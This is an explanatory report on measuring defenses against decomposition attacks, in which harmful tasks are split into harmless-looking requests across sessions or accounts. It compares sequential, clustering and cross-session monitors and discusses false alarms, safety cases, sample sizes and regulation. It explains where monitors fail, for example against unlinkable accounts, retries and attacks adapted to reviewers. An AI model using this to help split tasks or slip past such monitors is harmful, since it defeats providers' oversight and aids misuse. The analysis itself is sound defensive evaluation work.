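A sequential monitor judges after each request in a conversation whether the requests so far lead toward a harmful goal. Yueh-Han and colleagues introduced a lightweight version in 2025. Steinberg and Gal report that it detects about 93% of decomposition attacks in agent and image-generation tasks. That figure should be reported with a false alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged every conversation would detect 100% of attacks.

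Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, independently tested a monitor of the same general design. They used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from Yueh-Han and colleagues' dataset, each already split into steps. Google's Gemma 4 model played both the agent and its tools. When false alarms were limited to 10% of harmless conversations, the sequential monitor caught 95.6% of the harmful ones. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4%, so reading the history helped. However, few services could tolerate interrupting one harmless conversation in ten.

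Pramod and colleagues also measured whether flags came within a harm window, which they defined as the period from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal. The sequential monitor's first flag fell inside this window in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, even at the threshold that gave the best timing, and nearly all the other first flags came too early.

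Many of the early flags were still useful because they fell on the user's message just before the first harmful action, and stopping the conversation there would have prevented the harm. Others came during preparation, when a service would have had little justification for interrupting. A version that judged the agent's actions, with the same history, caught almost as many harmful conversations (94.3%) and placed its first flag inside the window in 43.3% of them.

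The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused. Pramod and colleagues made altered copies of the harmful conversations, in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm follows, though a provider might want to know about a user who had made a harmful request.

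How much two safeguards stop together depends on how far the tasks they stop overlap. Suppose a model refuses 17% of decomposed tasks and a monitor catches 93%. Together they stop 94% if their failures are independent, but only 93% if the monitor catches every task that the model refuses. If the model refuses every task that the monitor misses, they stop all of the tasks. An evaluator has to run the two together to find out which case is closest to the truth.

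### Finding related requests in other sessions

A monitor that reads only one conversation can't connect the steps of a task split across several. The defense in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* searches past requests for those most likely to serve the same purpose as the new one, and a language model then judges them together. Ordinary search software looks for similar wording, but requests from the same task may share few words. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to place requests from the same task close together.

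When Llama-3.1-8B judged each request with one match, it flagged 49.5% of the harmful cases. With five matches it flagged 76.5%, and 91% of its flags were correct. Replacing the search results with five requests known to come from the same task raised detection by only one point, to 77.5%. The judge therefore seems to have missed most of the remaining cases because it failed to recognize the purpose, as many models did in the experiments on missing history.

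The 91% would not hold in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer than in a test set. If half the test requests were harmful, the 91% would correspond to false alarms on about 7% of the harmless ones. The test was also easier than live use because, for each request, the bank contained all the other pieces of the task, including those an attacker would not have sent yet. In a live service, the bank would contain no other pieces of the task when the first one arrived.

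The researchers also tested the search among 50,000 real user requests. The top match came from the right task 95.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 77.2% when they added closely related requests from other tasks. For harmful tasks in the hardest version of the test, the search models they compared were right only 51% to 62% of the time. A large commercial service's bank would contain far more than 50,000 requests, many of them on similar subjects.

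### Clustering requests across accounts

Several of the researchers behind the per-user monitor later built one that works across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe how it handles each request:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score, based only on the current conversation.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content. The system compares this list with the average for each existing cluster of similar conversations.
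3. The request joins the closest clusters, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

Several moderately suspicious requests can trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. Comparing a new request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every past request, and few requests reach the last step. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

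To test the clustering monitor, the researchers hid cyberattack exercises among records of ordinary coding and web tasks. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87% of attack campaigns, with false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75%, with false alarms in 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both with false alarms in about 1.5%. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, which is usual for a commercial service.

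Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, knowing fully how it worked. They found that one attack could be split across neighboring clusters, and that old, ambiguous evidence caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt under different accounts. The researchers do not present the monitor as a complete solution, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and finish part of a task.

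### When the service cannot link identities

Clustering depends on the pieces having something recognizable in common. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines what a defender can do when nothing in the requests or account data shows who will combine the answers. For example, three accounts that each ask for a routine piece of code might belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the service has identical records in both cases, any rule it follows will treat them the same way. A better language model can't solve this problem, because the text of the requests doesn't show whether one person will combine the answers.

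The defender then has to trade missed attacks against blocked ordinary users. For an attacker who makes one attempt, and whose requests look just like those of ordinary users, the lowest possible attack success rate is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the expected number of ordinary requests for the same functions that the defender blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the paper's data, D is 17.5% of those requests. A defender who will block no more than 1% of them therefore still lets about 94% of attacks succeed.

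A defender can stop attacks while blocking fewer ordinary requests if ordinary users return through familiar accounts and attacks come from new ones. In the most favorable arrangement tested, an ideal defender stopped every attack limited to one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of ordinary requests for the same functions. If the attacker can retry, this advantage disappears, and the attack success rate approaches 100% as retries increase.

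The paper also tests practical defenses, including adapted versions of the sequential and clustering monitors. Each defense may block at most 1% of ordinary requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best defense within those limits reduced the attack success rate only to 97.6%. On new families of tasks, the adapted sequential monitor reduced the rate to 2.5%, but it blocked 65% of the ordinary requests for the same functions.

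These results contrast sharply with those for *TwinGate*, a monitor that uses no account information. In its original test, it caught more than 76% of malicious goals while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The later comparison, led by the same researcher, included an adapted version that blocked nothing at its chosen setting. The later test is harder because it includes ordinary users who ask for the same functions that the attacker needs. Leaving such users out of a test can make a monitor look much better than it is.

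A high blocking rate matters more to a service when those requests are common. If they make up 1% of ordinary traffic, blocking 65% of them and a very small share of unrelated requests would turn away about 0.7% of ordinary traffic. A provider might accept that, but the blocking would mainly affect people such as security engineers, who could lose most of the help they need.

The tasks in this paper are synthetic programming exercises, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of misuse. The argument about identical records is more general, and suggests that a provider needs information or limits from outside the requests, such as identity checks, payment records or restrictions on tools. Brown and colleagues point out that opening and verifying new accounts takes an attacker time and money, and may leave a pattern that the provider can detect.

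### How many flagged users are innocent

Even a monitor with low error rates will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. Its monitor detects 93% of attackers and raises false alarms on 1% of everyone else. The 1% is an assumption, not a measured rate.

Attackers flagged: 0.93 × 100 = 93

Innocent users flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

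Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is an attacker. The false alarm rate affects this share much more than the detection rate does.

| False alarm rate | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 48% |

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the provider does with flagged accounts. Banning 10,000 innocent users to stop 93 attackers would be hard to defend. Having staff review each flagged account for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours. If the reviewers recognized 95% of the attackers and wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent users, 88 attackers and about 100 innocent users would still be flagged. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, which is optimistic because a person may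 well misjudge the same user histories that the monitor misclassifies.

The clustering monitor's false alarm rate of about 1.5% is per conversation, so a harmless user who held 50 conversations would have about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. A provider that bans users after one flag would need a far lower rate than one that only refuses the flagged request.

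### Inspecting the assembled product

When the pieces of a task come together in one place, a service can inspect the result instead of trying to work out who sent each request. Software is the clearest example, since the separate changes end up in the same program. Steinberg and Gal tested this by giving AI code reviewers the combined changes from the three MOSAIC-Bench tickets.

Across ten setups, reviewers acting as ordinary senior engineers approved an average of 24.8% of the exploitable changes. Giving them the whole codebase lowered this to 16.4%. Five of the setups also ran with instructions to look for vulnerabilities, and in those runs they approved between 3.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 17.6% (GPT-5.4).

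The instructions made the largest difference to Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model. It approved about 60% of the exploitable changes as an ordinary reviewer but only 11.6% when told to look for vulnerabilities. Each Gemma review cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with about 20 cents for GPT-5.3, which approved 5.5% of the exploitable changes. Gemma raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real changes from GitHub. An evaluator would need another reviewer's false alarm rate to compare that reviewer with Gemma, because a reviewer can approve few exploitable changes simply by rejecting a lot of code.

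Here too, most flags would be false alarms if attacks were rare. If 10 of 10,000 changes were attacks of this kind, Gemma would catch about nine of them and flag about 460 sound changes. But a false alarm on code usually means an engineer has to take a second look, which is much easier to accept than a wrongly closed account.

Steinberg and Gal selected their ticket chains partly by how ordinary reviewers responded to them, and did not adapt the attacks to the stricter instructions. An attacker who expected a security review might do better, so these approval rates could be underestimates for a service whose attackers know how it reviews code. The approach also requires access to the finished product, and a provider whose model answers separate biology questions may never receive the document that combines the answers.

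### What outsiders cannot test

An outside tester can open accounts, run a split task with permission, and record whether the service intervenes before the task is complete. GAO ran similar covert tests within single conversations. But the tester can observe only refusals, warnings and suspensions. If none of these occurs, the monitor may have missed the task or flagged the account for a review that came too late.

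False alarms are even harder for outside testers to measure, because they affect other users. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* acknowledges that estimating how common these attacks are would require private usage logs. Public conversation datasets also lack reliable information about which accounts belong to the same person. Providers have the private logs, but keeping and searching them for this purpose raises privacy problems.

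Providers' disclosures so far mainly show that they can connect requests, with little evidence of how reliably they do it. Anthropic has described Clio, a system that groups millions of conversations and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues note that it came without a quantitative evaluation. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts involved. It did not specify how the attackers divided their work among those accounts, so the case can't show how well its monitoring handles unlinked accounts. As noted earlier, OpenAI's published description of its monitoring leaves unclear whether it connects sessions.

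A provider could show much about how well its monitoring works without releasing anyone's conversations. It could publish the share of flagged accounts that reviewers confirm as harmful, the usual time between the first request and the intervention, and the number of successful appeals. It could also let an auditor plant test campaigns in live traffic without telling the monitoring team. If the service stopped 93 of 100 such campaigns before completion, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate against similar campaigns would be about 86% to 97%.

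## What an evaluation must show before a claim covers more than one scope

A developer may want to claim that its model is hard to misuse whether a harmful task arrives whole or in pieces. The evaluator has to test at both scopes, but the resulting rates alone don't support the claim, because each can have a cause unrelated to safety. The evaluator must establish seven propositions to rule out such causes.

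| Proposition | Evidence that supports it | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks match | Same goals, tools, total budget and scoring at both scopes | Harmless control tasks show the same gap |
| The pieces are harmless alone | People who don't know the goal find the pieces ordinary | Most refusals fall on a few openly suspicious pieces |
| The model is able to do the work | It completes most of the tasks' harmless twins | It fails the twins about as often as the harmful tasks |
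| The model's help matters | Attackers do worse with only search and the best open model they can run | They do equally well without the guarded model |
| The report states the attempt budget | Limits on tries, time and money, fixed in advance | The success rate is still rising when the budget runs out |
| The tested configuration is the deployed one | Version, settings, tools, filters and fallback model all match | Customers can change a setting that raises the success rate |
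| Safeguards across requests were on | Planted tasks in realistic traffic, with detection times and false alarms | Flags come after the attacker has every piece |

If an evaluation can't establish everything a broad claim requires, the developer can often still make a narrower one. If the evaluation didn't include matched harmless tasks, the developer can say that attacks seldom succeeded, but not that the model's caution was the reason. If it didn't test attacks spread over several accounts, the claim should cover only attacks from a single account.

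An evaluator who is 95% confident in each of the seven propositions, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 70% confident that all seven hold (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

### Safety cases

A safety case is a way to organize such propositions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. Scope here means the whole setting of use, including attack scope.

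Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, present a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of a certain large-scale harm above a threshold T. It rests on three claims: the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known path, the safeguards keep the risk on that path below T, and the developer will keep the safeguards working.

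The evidence about the safeguards comes mainly from a red-team exercise:

1. Experts write harmful requests that represent the stages of the path, and the team building the safeguards doesn't see them.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards.
3. The developer plots the time each red-teamer has spent against the number of requests fulfilled.
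4. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team estimates, and combines the plots into one curve.

The curve shows how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of causing the harm after spending time t with an unguarded assistant, Q the number of harmful requests the novice makes per day, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, the chance of success p_post satisfies

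p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. For example, 60 requests at three a day take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days in total.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a success and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The uplift is this risk minus the risk if the assistant did not exist. (The published formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, which looks like a misprint.) Safeguards therefore reduce risk by making attempts take longer than most novices will persist.

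Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The number of attempts and the persistence of attackers are largely expert guesses, so the method is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for its final figure.

### When the unit is a decomposed task

The example already allows some splitting, since red-teamers may break a request into subparts, use any number of interactions and submit whichever parts of the answers they like. But the exercise counts fulfilled requests, while a test of split tasks should count how many tasks were completed. A red-teamer who obtains five of six necessary pieces has 83% of the answers but may be unable to do any harm without the sixth.

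The evaluation also has to measure the time spent on different work. If the model answers the pieces freely, getting past refusals takes almost no time, and the attacker spends most of the time dividing the task, correcting failed pieces and combining the answers. In the example above, if this work took half an hour per request, 60 requests would take 30 hours, or about four working days. The attacker would get as far in 24 days as in 60 days under the earlier calculation.

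Bans and software updates may delay an attacker much less when the task is split into harmless-looking pieces. The hypothetical developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The pieces would rarely trigger a ban or draw attention to a new method. An evaluator who measured the delay from bans using openly harmful requests, then added it to the result of a decomposed test, would overstate the protection. Evaluators have to measure the delay from a stateful monitor using the pieces themselves.

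The red team needs people who are good at splitting tasks. In the example, the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because shareholders might want the model to pass.

Speed is the hardest problem. The developer allows itself a month to fix a deployment whose estimated risk is approaching T. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards became public and the risk took three months to pass T, so a month was enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is difficult to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. Some decomposed tasks are like this. The MOSAIC-Bench chains, for example, need only three tickets. A fix that takes a month cannot stop an attacker who finishes in an afternoon, so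 the safeguards would have to stop the task while it is under way.

### How many tasks are enough

If an attacker fails in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit p on the success rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly 3/n. No successes in 300 trials therefore bound the rate at about 1%. When successes are common, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side of the measured rate p.

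| Independent trials | Upper limit after no successes | Margin for a rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | ±18 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed none of DecompBench's 253 whole tasks, which puts the upper limit on its true completion rate at 1.2%. It completed 48.2% of the split tasks, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

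Conley and Chang use the margin formula throughout their study of Cisco's tests and warn that it can understate the uncertainty in small groups. When no attack succeeds, the formula gives a margin of zero, however few trials there were. Most combinations of model and harm category in their multi-turn data have only five attacks. If all five fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

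The trials also have to be independent. DecompBench's tasks grew from 101 seeds, or about 2.5 tasks per seed. If results for tasks from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark provides only as much information as

253 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 145

independent tasks, and the margin for Sol grows to about 8 points.

Repeating a few tasks many times is a worse mistake. If 5% of harmful tasks always succeed against a model and the rest never do, a tester who picks ten tasks at random and tries each 30 times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. The formula would then give an upper limit of 1%, a fifth of the true rate. Repeated attempts can measure how much persistence helps an attacker, but a tester has to try more tasks to learn how widely the result applies.

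### When one model's result can stand for another's

A developer that has fully tested one model on harmful tasks split into steps may be able to run a smaller test on another model in the same family. This bridging test checks whether the new model is worse than the first by more than an agreed margin.

1. The developer and whoever will rely on the result agree on the margin before the test, such as 10 points.
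2. The tester runs the same sample of split tasks on both models, with the new model configured as customers will use it.
3. The existing result stands in for a full test only if the upper confidence limit on the increase in attack success is below the margin.

The number of tasks needed is roughly

n = 6.2 × d / m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of tasks on which the two models have different outcomes. This gives the new model an 80% chance of passing if it is exactly as safe as the reference, with a one-sided confidence level of 95%. If d is 30%, a 20-point margin needs about 46 tasks, a 10-point margin about 185 and a 5-point margin about 740. A bridging test therefore saves much work only if the people relying on it can accept a wide margin.

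A claim extended to a new scope has to be tested at that scope. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both completed none of DecompBench's tasks when given them whole, so a test comparing the two models on direct requests would have found no difference. A developer who then assumed that Opus's result on split tasks also applied to Haiku would have underestimated Haiku's completion rate by 25 percentage points.

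Any change in training, tools or settings requires a new test. Even a setting that customers control can affect the results, as reasoning effort did for GPT-6 Astra. Each new model should also be compared with the original reference model rather than its predecessor. Otherwise, if the test allows a drop of up to 10 points, five successive models could each pass while being 9 points worse than the last, and the fifth would be 45 points worse than the reference model.

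### What the EU Code allows

Developers can choose to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets these companies rely on a similar model, but only for some purposes and under strict conditions.

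The company first needs a "safe reference model". This model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know the model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

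- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences;
- the company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe the risk is higher.

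The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

In return, the company doesn't have to get an independent outside evaluation of that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It may also be able to skip some six-monthly updates and public summaries. The chapter contains no similar exemption from the company's own evaluations, so the company can't use the Code to replace all testing of a new model with an older model's refusal rate.

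The terms are stricter than a bridging test because a clearly more capable successor can't qualify, but they are weaker on attack scope. Haiku could score below Opus on every ability benchmark and still complete more split tasks, as it did in DecompBench. A developer that had never run a decomposed test wouldn't know of this difference, and the Code covers only known differences. A model released before the chapter can also serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment.

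The Code requires evaluators to match the skill of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios and to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, but it doesn't specify an attack scope for misuse tests. If those scenarios include attackers who split tasks, a test limited to single requests would be hard to defend. Because the company writes the scenarios, the AI Office should check whether they include task splitting.

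The Code's rules on changes to a model are close to the bridging approach. A company must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially change what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

### Cisco's 15-point rule

Conley and Chang propose a simpler check, which compares a model's attack success rates for single prompts and multi-turn attacks. If the two rates differ by more than 15 points, they recommend reviewing the model by hand before deployment. Eight of the 15 models in their study exceeded this threshold.

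Three of the eight were Amazon's Nova models. Their rates fell in conversation, and one had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. A review is still reasonable in such cases, because the two tests probably weren't comparable.

The more serious weakness is that the rule passes models that do badly at both scopes. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed most of the harmful tasks in MT-AgentRisk at both scopes, but it would pass because its gap was only 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 would also pass on Cisco's data, even though its rate rose fivefold in conversation.

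The choice of 15 points is hard to assess because Conley and Chang don't give a reason for it comparable to the one they give for their 3-point limit. That separate limit covers how much worse a new release may do on the most successful kinds of single-prompt attack, and they chose 3 points because it is more than the largest margin of error in their single-prompt rates. All seven agents in DecompBench would exceed 15 points when tasks are split, so the rule would rightly send them all to review but couldn't help a buyer choose among them.

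A ceiling at each scope would fix the main problem. A developer could hold back any model whose upper confidence limit exceeds, say, 20% at either scope, and use the gap between scopes only as a reason to investigate its cause. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 would fail at both scopes.

### OpenAI's safety cases and the US audits

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. They address whether a training run is safe to continue, not whether a customer can misuse the finished model by splitting a task.

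OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It places protection against misuse "at scale" in the release stage, so OpenAI would need to specify the attack scope in a safety case for that stage. "Scale" could refer to many users or to one attacker with many accounts, and evidence about the first wouldn't support a claim about the second. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under EU and California law, applies to its released models, so an evaluator can ask whether OpenAI relies on the Code's terms for similar models and whether it has compared those models on split tasks.

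In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so no requirement about attack scope had been settled in early December. An auditor of internal controls might only check that a company followed its own testing procedures, so a company that tests only single requests could pass. To prevent this, the standards would have to require results at each scope.

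### Wording the claim

A developer could take GPT-5.6 Sol's DecompBench results for whole tasks and write:

> GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 94% of harmful tasks, and attacks on it do not succeed.

Both halves have some basis in the data, but the sentence omits the scope, the tasks, the number of attempts and the results for split tasks. A version that fits the evidence is longer:

In one run on 253 simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 93.7% and completed none when each task arrived in a single prompt. When the same tasks were split into harmless-looking pieces across separate sessions, with files kept between them, it refused 16.6% and completed 48.2%, with a margin of error of at least 6 points. These rates apply to the tested version and agent software. The test did not measure repeated attempts by a determined attacker, attacks using several accounts, monitoring across requests, or what an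 attacker could achieve without the model.
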